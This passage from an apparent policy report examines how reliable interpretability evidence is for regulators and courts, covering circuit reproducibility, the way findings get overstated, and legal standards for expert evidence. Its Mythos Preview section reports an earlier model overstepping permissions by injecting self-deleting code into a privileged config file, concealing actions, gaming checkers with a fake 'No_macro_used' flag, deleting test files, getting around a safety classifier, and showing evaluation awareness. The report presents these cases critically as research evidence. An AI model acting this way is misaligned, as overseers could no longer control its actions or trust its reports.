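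The headline figure of 73.2% therefore overstates how much analysts would disagree if they had first agreed on how large a circuit to look for. The remaining 27.5% is still above the 20% threshold Mahale set in advance for a problem. Also leaving size out of the statement lowers the figure only to 27.1%.

The number has other limitations. Mahale worked alone, on one task and one small, old model, and the result has not been tested on larger models. A second study on another small model, Pythia-160m, was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026. Just over half of the 7,561 claims came from one of the four measures of circuit quality, because the other three rejected most circuits. The calculation also gives every combination of settings equal weight. Analysts would mostly choose familiar defaults, so two of them might agree more often than two combinations drawn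 at random.

### Whether the circuits really differ

The flip rate would matter less if the different circuits were interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. The team studied a copying task, in which a model that has read "A B C D" and later reads "A B C" should continue with "D". They ran the same search with common words and with rare words, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, which a researcher might easily have taken as evidence of two mechanisms.

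But circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team trained small models to use two separate rules, and its tests detected the difference. If circuit searches generally work like this, Mahale's flip rate may only reflect which of many equivalent circuits each analyst happened to find.

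Mahale tested this by checking whether different circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but circuits can agree often by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

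That answers the objection for these circuits, but the smallest ones got only about 51% of examples right. An auditor could reasonably reject such a circuit for failing to reproduce the behaviour, without asking whether a colleague would find the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits that did the task well. A stricter minimum for accuracy might have lowered Mahale's flip rate, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

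The searches did find something real. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of connections of equal size, and the random sets had a higher flip rate (42.3%, against 27.5% for the circuits). The order reversed when Mahale pooled all sizes, because a large random set touches every component and can only produce one statement. An overseer can reasonably conclude that circuits carry information about a model, but that a statement based on a single search is still too unstable to file.

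### Auditing the research itself

Lan and colleagues want to change how the field checks its work. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of published results never appears in a paper. For example, one researcher retested a well-known circuit for the name-completion task with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result is in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where a regulator's technical adviser would be unlikely to find it.

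Their first proposal is continuous review, on a shared platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and corrections at any time after publication. The community would then turn recurring lessons into short guidelines, such as testing a method on a randomised model or using more than one set of prompts. Biologists did something similar in 2001, when they agreed on the minimum information that a report of a gene-expression experiment must include. Finally, software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and would warn everyone relying on the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

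They illustrate an audit with an invented study in which researchers claim to have found the components that let a model recognise heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors reproduce the main results and find nothing wrong with the prompts. Then they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recalculate with logit differences, they find that several components that had looked important have no effect or the opposite effect, and they reject the central claim. The example is well chosen because the measure of success was also the most influential of Mahale's seven choices.

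The platform doesn't have users yet, and it would depend on people doing checks that currently earn them little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing records will earn them more. They would also use language models to trace and score claims, so auditors would need to understand the errors those models make. They answer the complaint that the field is too young for standards by arguing that early drafts would at least show where researchers disagree. They want the guidelines tested in practice before anyone adopts them, and they warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

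That caution is sensible, but requiring standards before any use of the evidence could deprive regulators of useful leads. The European Commission may have to judge incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic long before such guidelines exist, and even an unstable circuit can suggest what investigators should test. The case for waiting is much stronger when a developer offers the circuit itself as proof.

### Truth or only agreement

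If a standards body picked one option for each of Mahale's seven choices, every analyst would run the same program on the same prompts and get the same circuit. The flip rate would fall to zero without anyone learning more about the model.

A fixed protocol would prevent a developer from trying dozens of settings and filing the most flattering result. But a bad protocol could lead every analyst to the same wrong answer, and several common practices would be poor candidates for a standard. According to Bayat Makou's group, most circuit studies test a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components left in place, including those the search did not select. On the copying task, this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

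Auditors can also agree on a spurious finding. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using a language model with random weights. A probe could still predict, with some success, whether a film review was positive. Two auditors following the same procedure would have agreed that this untrained model represented sentiment.

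Even a sound protocol can be too narrow. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different phrasings of the same grammatical task, with almost no overlap between the circuits for two groups of phrasings. If a standard prescribed one phrasing, analysts would agree on a circuit that might play no part when a customer worded the request differently. A regulator would want to see any disagreement between analysts who used different phrasings, because it could show that the model's circuit depends on the wording.

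A useful standard would therefore have to test the method as well as fix the settings. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model takes little effort and would catch the dead-salmon problem. Wu and Jaburi's proofs require far more effort, and so far they work only on tiny networks. Researchers also have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems.

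The most direct check is to test whether a method recovers a known mechanism. Lan and colleagues point to InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial models with known circuits. Results from a method that fails on these models don't belong in a regulatory file. Even a method that succeeds could still fail on a commercial model, because nobody knows the correct mechanisms in advance.

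## How findings are misread and overstated on the way to non-specialists

An overseer can misread even a finding that every competent analyst would reproduce. Each view of mechanistic evidence therefore depends partly on whether people who cannot check the evidence give it the right weight. Little research addresses this directly. One experiment used a language model as the auditor, and a longer line of psychology experiments tested how people respond to evidence from neuroscience, which is similar in kind.

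### An auditor that cited the wrong case

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify what the passage required and of whom, quote the words supporting each point, and cite any other evidence it used. The model wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in total, and Yoo changed only the other evidence between them.

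In some conditions, the extra evidence was a set of observations about the text, such as its key sentences. In others, it was internal evidence recorded from a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. This included sparse autoencoder labels, word predictions read from the middle layers (using a method called the logit lens), the effects of steering, and short hypotheses in English about what the activations meant. A hybrid package contained both kinds. In the shuffled condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and Yoo did not tell the model that received it.

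Human reviewers wrote reference answers and then scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. The grounding score measures whether a report's main claims are based on specific words in the passage. The misuse score, where lower is better, measures whether the report reads too much into its evidence or relies on irrelevant internal evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
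|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations about the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both (hybrid) | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the model had only internal evidence, its reports looked better supported than they were. They cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.87 when the model had only observations about the text, but they were less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases. The reports cited almost as much evidence, 9.65 pieces on average, when it came from the wrong passage.

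Thirty-nine of the 60 shuffled reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those 39 included a warning that their evidence was weak. One of the 39 concerned Chinese rules that require inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and allow anyone to file a complaint. The report was partly right about the rules, but it cited evidence about transparency that belonged to another passage. A manager who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right might have approved it.

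Any report that cited the shuffled evidence was bound to score badly on misuse, so the score in the last row is less surprising than it looks. It is more telling that the model cited this evidence at all, since Yoo had told it to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding, and every entry came with caveats. The shuffled evidence also lowered correctness in 54 of the 60 cases, even though the model still had the right passage.

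The model tended to cite evidence that was easy to read. When it had all the internal evidence, it cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder labels but only 3% of the steering results, the only entries based on changing something inside Gemma. Yoo separately used activation patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to questions about rules. For questions about how strongly a rule binds, patching two layers closed 20% and 14% of the gap, but the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For questions about who holds authority, Yoo found no such place. The causal evidence was therefore much narrower than the labels that filled the reports.

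The hybrid package gave the best results. It made the reports more useful than text observations alone did in 17 cases and less useful in three. Yoo thinks that evidence from the passage may have kept the reports grounded in the text, while the internal evidence was secondary. But the hybrid package contained about 23 items and the text observations only about three, so the improvement might have come from the amount of evidence. Misuse also rose in all 60 cases.

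This experiment doesn't show how a human auditor would behave, and Yoo does not claim that it does. A stronger language model might have noticed the mismatch. Internal evidence was also unlikely to help with this task, because a small model's activations cannot settle what a Chinese regulation means. Activations would be much more useful to an auditor looking for a hidden objective. The reviewers' correctness scores are also less reliable than their misuse scores. On a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers agreed closely about misuse (a weighted kappa of 0.88) but only weakly about correctness (0.25).

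### What brain science does to an explanation

Psychologists have studied a comparable problem, in which readers get a technical account of what happens inside a brain and cannot check it. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings with either good explanations or bad ones that only restated the finding. Some explanations also included a statement about the brain that explained nothing.

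One study asked people to rate good and bad explanations of findings, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge other people's knowledge, and the irrelevant addition was that brain scans traced the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe. According to the summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), such additions raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included the irrelevant material.

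Brain images seemed to have a similar effect. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) asked 156 undergraduates to read invented news articles with bad arguments. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture, although all three versions conveyed the same information. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. Those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion, and adding a paragraph of expert criticism made no significant difference.

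The effects were small to medium, and later experiments found little effect from pictures. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the BBC experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The original estimate was 0.26.

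The effect of words replicated much better. The same team ran five replications of Weisberg's experiment and estimated that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. They suggest that a picture may add little once the text has swayed the reader. If the comparison with AI holds, overseers should worry more about fluent sentences describing activations, which the newest interpretability tools produce, than about colourful maps of them.

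*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports an experiment with 322 people. Readers were more satisfied with longer explanations and with explanations that mentioned neuroscience, and the two effects were independent.

Expertise seems to help, but it is unclear what kind. In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth's team found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The expertise scale ran from people who had not finished school to professors of neuroscience, so it mixed general education with knowledge of the field. A judge is highly educated but would be a novice in interpretability, and we cannot tell from this study whether education or knowledge of the field matters more. The effect also varies between groups. Over 15 years, the same team tested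 887 biology and biochemistry students with a single example, and found that irrelevant neuroscience barely changed the rating of a bad explanation and lowered that of a good one.

Readers sometimes discount technical evidence when they dislike its conclusion. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result fitted their existing beliefs and criticised the same study when its result contradicted them. A board that wants to release a model might therefore accept a reassuring probe result and ask hard questions only about an alarming one.

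Research on explanations of AI systems also gives reason for caution. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes.

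None of these experiments gave mechanistic evidence to a regulator, judge, auditor or board member. They tested students, online volunteers and data scientists, and the best guess from their results is that describing a model's internals will make a claim somewhat more credible than it deserves, though probably not by a huge amount, and that warnings alone will not remove the effect. Researchers could easily adapt Yoo's shuffled condition into a better test by giving working auditors a file in which some of the internal evidence came from a different model and counting how many noticed.

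### From activations to a headline

A finding about Claude Mythos Preview shows how wording can become stronger as people repeat it. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results, describes a session in which an earlier version of the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. The model injected code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, it explained that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls this explanation technically plausible.

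The model's output had included the word "sneaky" for its own approach, but this comment left the purpose of the clean-up open to interpretation, so researchers looked at the activations. Features labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment were active during the exploit and clean-up. An activation verbalizer, the same kind of tool that generates an NLA's explanations, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step. The news outlet Transformer reported this under the headline *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

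| Stage | Wording | What somebody added |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Activations while the model wrote and ran its code | The choice of session, layer and tokens |
| Labels | "Strategic manipulation", "cleanup to avoid detection" | Everyday words for numerical patterns |
| Anthropic's summary | Earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive" | A mental state |
| Transformer's article | The model "knew" it was breaking rules and "chose" to do so | A decision, followed by a lie |
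| Transformer's headline | Mythos "knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it" | A general and continuing trait |

Much of the strengthening happened before journalists covered the findings. The system card's summary is less careful than its detailed analysis. In a different session, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Anthropic concluded that neither the features nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, although both indicated some awareness that those actions might be unsafe. Anthropic also warns in the system card that verbalizers may confabulate. A regulator who read only the summary would miss these reservations.

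Transformer's headline left out several caveats that its article included. The article reported that cover-ups were extremely rare and seemed to come only from earlier versions, and it quoted Anthropic's view that the model was trying to complete its task and had no hidden goal.

"Knew" may be a fair word for one of the sessions, in which an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem in a database. It then widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". This written reasoning supports a claim of deliberate concealment, and an overseer could reach that conclusion without the activations. The word has much weaker support where labels are the only evidence.

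A finding can be retold without being overstated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for a policy audience, attributed the incidents to earlier versions and described features "related to" concealment and strategic manipulation. That is close to Anthropic's wording. A policy reader would still need to know that a feature's label is a hypothesis.

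### What the 29% counted

A number can lose its context even more easily than a phrase, because it seems to need no explanation. Anthropic's summary states that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The detailed section, which counts the model's individual replies rather than whole transcripts, reports that 7.6% showed evaluation awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

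Both figures can be right because they count different things. A conversation with many turns counts as "aware" if one turn shows signs of awareness. Anthropic reports that 71.3% of separate conversations showed no unspoken awareness, which leaves 28.7%, presumably the source of the 29% figure. The share rises to more than half when counting whole investigations, which can include several conversations. Anthropic cautions that some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses the test more openly. A developer could truthfully report about 8%, 29% or "a majority", depending on the unit.

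The reading also came from one tool, a verbalizer, which the researchers applied to the activations just before each reply. A grader then checked the verbalizer's output for references to tests. The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. As a control, they checked about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal coding sessions and found signs of unspoken awareness in only seven. This suggests that the method does not flag test awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

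Transformer cited the 29% and wrote that Mythos appeared more aware of evaluations than Claude Opus 4.6. The figure cannot support that comparison because Anthropic had not applied the new method to earlier models. An online analysis by Failure-First misstated the finding, reporting that 29% of test transcripts showed "private safety-violation awareness via SAE features" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). The figure measured whether the model suspected a test, not whether it knew it was breaking a safety rule. The analysis also named the wrong tool. A regulator who relied on it would think Anthropic had caught the model knowingly misbehaving in more than a quarter of its tests.

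### The audit trail that interpretability was going to provide

Developers can also overstate what a method does without misreporting any particular result. In *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated sales sheet about research on the older Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic tells businesses that being able to explain AI decisions will be crucial in regulated industries such as financial services. It adds that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model produced a specific output.

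In accounting, an audit trail lets someone trace a figure back through every step to the original transactions. The sheet describes dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders. This method gives a list of active features, which can suggest what concepts were present but does not record every step that led to the output.

Anthropic's technical documents make more modest claims, even about much newer models. For Mythos Preview, the researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on a single middle layer of one version of the model. When they tried to explain how training had changed its harmful behaviour, they found it hard to trace the changes to particular internal representations. They sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, describes the company's interpretability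 work on recent models as "limited".

The sheet says that the research is at an early stage, and "promise" can express a hope as well as a commitment. But a bank's compliance officer could easily read the phrase as describing something the bank can buy. If the bank then told its supervisor that it had an audit trail for each loan decision, the claim would be false, even though nobody had misreported an experiment.

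### Five recurring misreadings

The first common mistake is to treat a label as the full meaning of a feature. In one session, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model planned a workaround that left the setting for the user to add. While it planned this, features labeled as policy violation and secrecy were active. An overseer who saw only those labels would probably conclude that the model believed it was doing wrong. But the verbalizer's text suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

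People also mistake correlation for cause. In another episode, the model was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbalizer's text referred to fooling a checker. The Substack writer akulakov told readers that the model had "reasoned about deception internally" and then "executed the deception". The variable is suspicious, but Anthropic says it did not test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected its output.

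A feature's label can mislead readers about its effect on a model's behaviour. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while a model searched for credentials, but when researchers strongly amplified it, the model stopped searching and often refused the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it. A regulator who ordered the company to remove every feature with an alarming label might remove part of what makes the model hold back from risky actions.

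A vivid case is easily mistaken for a general trait, as in Transformer's headline. Anthropic puts cover-ups at under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing of earlier versions, and reports no clear case in the final version. The way researchers find examples makes it more likely that readers will overgeneralize from them. To monitor training, researchers flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, discarded the uninteresting groups and read the most concerning ones. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but the resulting examples cannot show how common a problem is.

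Readers may also take a missing signal as evidence that nothing is there, when the tool may have failed to detect it. Anthropic's researchers interpreted two missing signals differently. When the model made the database query that revealed the answer, no worrying features were active, and the researchers took this as a sign that the query was an accident. In another session, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a grader, but no feature for awareness of graders was active. Here the researchers suspected that their sparse autoencoder was too limited to contain the feature.

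Either reading may be correct. But if the autoencoder can miss a model's awareness of a grader, it can also miss an intention to see the answer. An overseer should ask for the same standard of evidence in both cases, particularly when a failure to detect something favours the developer.

Finally, readers may take mental words literally. During training, a bug left Mythos Preview without the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, and Anthropic wrote that the model internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. In Transformer's version, the user had forgotten to provide the tool, and the model went ahead with an action "it perceived as shameful". The measurement shows that a pattern associated with guilt was active. That is not enough to show that the model felt guilty or understood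 the act as a person would, though a reader could easily assume so.

Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. It also explains in a footnote that it uses "reckless" as shorthand for behaviour, generally without implying anything about the model's reasoning. People who read the word in a headline or board summary will not see that explanation.

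## What courts have learned about expert evidence

Judges had to rule on science they could not check long before AI regulators did. Their rules aim to keep unreliable methods out of court and to stop experts from claiming more than a method can show. Forensic science shows how much damage an expert can do when courts enforce those rules weakly.

### How a judge decides whether to hear an expert

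In 1923 a murder defendant in Washington wanted an expert to testify that changes in his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. In Frye v. United States, the court refused because the technique had not gained general acceptance among scientists. Many American courts used that test for the next seventy years.

The US Supreme Court replaced it in federal courts with Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Trial judges now have to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested five questions, which lawyers call the Daubert factors:

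1. Can the technique be tested, and has anyone tested it?
2. Has it been through peer review and publication?
3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do any standards control how people use it?
5. Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Judges can weigh these as they see fit, and a method need not pass all five. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Court added that a judge may reject an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who concluded from a deception probe's high score that the model had lied to a customer would risk having that opinion rejected on this ground, even if the probe worked.

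Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as matters of how much weight to give the testimony. Under the rule, a judge who is unsure whether a probe works can't let the expert testify and rely on cross-examination to expose any flaws.

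English civil courts rely more on the expert's duty to the court. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert must help the court, and this duty overrides any obligation to the paying client. Experts must consider facts that count against their opinion and, where specialists disagree, summarise the range of views and give reasons for their own. An analyst who had found one circuit would therefore have to tell the court that other defensible settings can produce a different one, as Mahale's flip rate showed. Since 2011, clients in England have also been able to sue their own experts for negligence.

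A duty of candour works only if experts know the limits of their method. An expert who sincerely overrates a technique will pass the overestimate on to the court.

### What became of Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it may not cover a machine's output that a party offers without an expert. For example, someone with no expertise in facial recognition could run a program and present its result, and nobody can cross-examine the program. In 2025 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

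The proposal is not law and may never become law. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to publish it for another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needs the rule at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the business group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

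Critics of the proposed rule doubt that parties are offering AI evidence without an expert. One witness testified that a search for cases in which someone tried to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert had found none by January 2026 (U.S. Courts, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents also feared that the rule would encourage parties to leave out the expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

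The revised draft is useful to regulators even if no court applies it. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access.

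Furman reports that the note also says a court should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain its reasoning, but that the party offering it may overcome this problem with validation studies that show a low error rate. An NLA is such a system, so a developer that offered an NLA's explanations without an expert would need to show how often they are wrong. Nobody has measured the error rate for claims such as "the model suspected a test".

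### The hair examiners

FBI examiners spent decades comparing hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects under a microscope. The method can exclude some people, because hairs differ in colour and structure. But nobody knows how many people have hairs that look alike, and examiners often testified as if they knew.

In April 2015, the FBI and the US Justice Department announced the first results of a review of hair evidence in cases from before 2000, which they had conducted with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Reviewers had found 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution, and the testimony contained scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them (96%). Of the 28 examiners whose work they checked, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and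 the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the defendants had already been executed.

The reviewers looked for three errors. Some examiners claimed that a hair came from one person and nobody else. Others gave a probability without data to support it, or cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers as if it measured their accuracy. An interpretability researcher who has examined thousands of features could easily make the last mistake.

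The review showed that trained examiners had overstated their evidence for decades in front of judges and defence lawyers who were supposed to stop them. It did not show that the 257 defendants were innocent, or that hair microscopy is worthless. But some matches were wrong. In a study published in 2002, FBI scientists ran DNA tests on 80 hairs that examiners had matched to a person, and the tests ruled out that person in nine cases.

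### Valid in general and valid in this case

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported on several forensic methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints and marks on bullets. Its report separated two questions that courts had often merged.

For foundational validity, which concerns the method in general, PCAST wanted studies showing that examiners get repeatable, reproducible and accurate results under realistic conditions, with an estimate of how often they are wrong. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably, has actually done so, and claims no more than the studies support. PCAST insisted that experience and good professional practice cannot replace measured error rates.

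Most of the methods did badly. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but warned that the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It found only one suitably designed study of firearms comparison, too few to establish validity, and it considered bite-mark comparison far from valid.

Those fingerprint figures are the upper ends of confidence intervals and not the observed rates. PCAST chose them because a small study can make a method look better than it is. If a method makes no errors in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

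$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 tests without a false alarm, a method's true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. An expert who told a jury that the method "has never been wrong" would mislead them, even though the statement was true.

The Justice Department rejected PCAST's main recommendations, and many forensic examiners complained that the council had ignored relevant research by accepting only certain kinds of study. Courts mostly kept admitting the evidence. The rule-makers considered regulating forensic testimony specifically in Rule 702 (*Conference on Proposed Amendments*, 2019), but eventually amended the rule for all experts. The official note to the 2023 amendment advises judges to ask for a forensic method's error rate where possible, and tells experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective.

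### Putting a number on the strength of evidence

Many forensic scientists now prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose a shoeprint at a burglary matches the defendant's shoe. If the defendant left the print ($H_1$), the examiner would almost certainly see a match. If someone else did ($H_2$), there is a 1 in 50 chance of one. The ratio is 1 divided by 1/50, or 50. To find out how likely it is that the defendant left the print, a juror has to combine that ratio with the other evidence:

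$$\text{odds after the match} = LR \times \text{odds before the match}$$

If 1,000 other people could equally well have left the print, the odds that the defendant left it are 1 to 1,000 before the match. A stranger's shoe would match only 2% of the time, so the match multiplies the odds by 50. They become 50 to 1,000, a probability of slightly less than 5%. A juror might wrongly conclude from the same 2% that the defendant is 98% likely to have left the print. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

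Experts often translate ratios into words to spare jurors the arithmetic. On the scale that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published in 2015, a ratio between 2 and 10 counts as "weak support" for the first explanation, 10 to 100 as "moderate support", and anything over a million as "extremely strong support".

Verbal descriptions of the strength of evidence, such as "weak support", do not work well on jurors. Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that people who were told that evidence gave weak support to the prosecution's case often became *less* convinced of guilt. In a follow-up a year later, numbers conveyed the expert's meaning more accurately than words. In 2015, William Thompson and Eryn Newman tested 541 online participants using DNA and shoeprint evidence. The strength of the DNA evidence affected verdicts however the expert expressed it. The strength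 of the shoeprint evidence affected verdicts only if the expert stated the chance of a coincidental match, and not if the expert gave a likelihood ratio or its equivalent in words. Participants commonly misinterpreted all the formats.

The safest practice is probably to report the likelihood ratio, its verbal equivalent and the alternative explanation together. Interpretability researchers would find this difficult because they rarely have the ratio. "Strong internal evidence of deception" sounds like a phrase from a forensic scale, but it isn't based on a ratio unless someone has measured how often the same signal appears in honest models.

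### Reading a mind from its internal signals

The closest precedent for a deception probe is United States v. Semrau (2012), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie-detection test based on brain scans. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, faced charges of defrauding Medicare and other health programmes. He argued that he had not meant to bill them wrongly, and hired Steven Laken, head of the company Cephos, to test whether he was telling the truth.

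Laken used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Lying tends to increase activity in certain regions, so the test compares a person's brain activity when answering questions about the alleged crime with their activity when answering neutral questions. Laken scanned Semrau twice, asking about a different billing practice each time, and concluded that he was truthful in one scan and deceptive in the other. Laken attributed the deceptive result to fatigue, shortened the questions and scanned Semrau again. This time he concluded that Semrau was truthful.

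The trial court accepted that researchers could test the technique and had published peer-reviewed studies of it. But the error rates came from laboratory experiments in which volunteers lied when told to, with little at stake. Nobody knew the error rate for people facing prison. Semrau was also 63, while the volunteers were between 18 and 50. Laken had departed from his own protocol by running the extra scan, and scientists did not generally accept the technique for use in real cases.

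Laken also conceded that he could say Semrau had been truthful overall, but not whether he had been truthful on any particular question. This would have limited the value of the testimony even if the scans worked perfectly. The court also objected that Semrau had risked nothing by taking the tests, because the defence had arranged them without telling the prosecution and nobody would have heard about a bad result.

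Each of these problems could arise with a probe. Researchers often train probes on models they have instructed to lie. A probe that is accurate on average may also be wrong about the one reply in dispute. After an unwelcome result, a developer can rerun its analysis with other settings or keep the result to itself.

But the comparison is in some ways unfair to interpretability. An fMRI scanner measures blood flow, an indirect sign of neural activity, whereas a researcher can record a model's activations exactly. The researcher can also run the same model many times and change one thing inside it to see what happens, which was not possible with Semrau's brain. The trial judge left open the possibility of courts admitting fMRI lie detection after more testing and better standards, and probes could meet those conditions sooner than fMRI does.

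### Two courts and the contents of a model

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London each had to decide whether a model's weights contained copies of works it was trained on. Neither court relied on interpretability methods, though the question seems suited to them.

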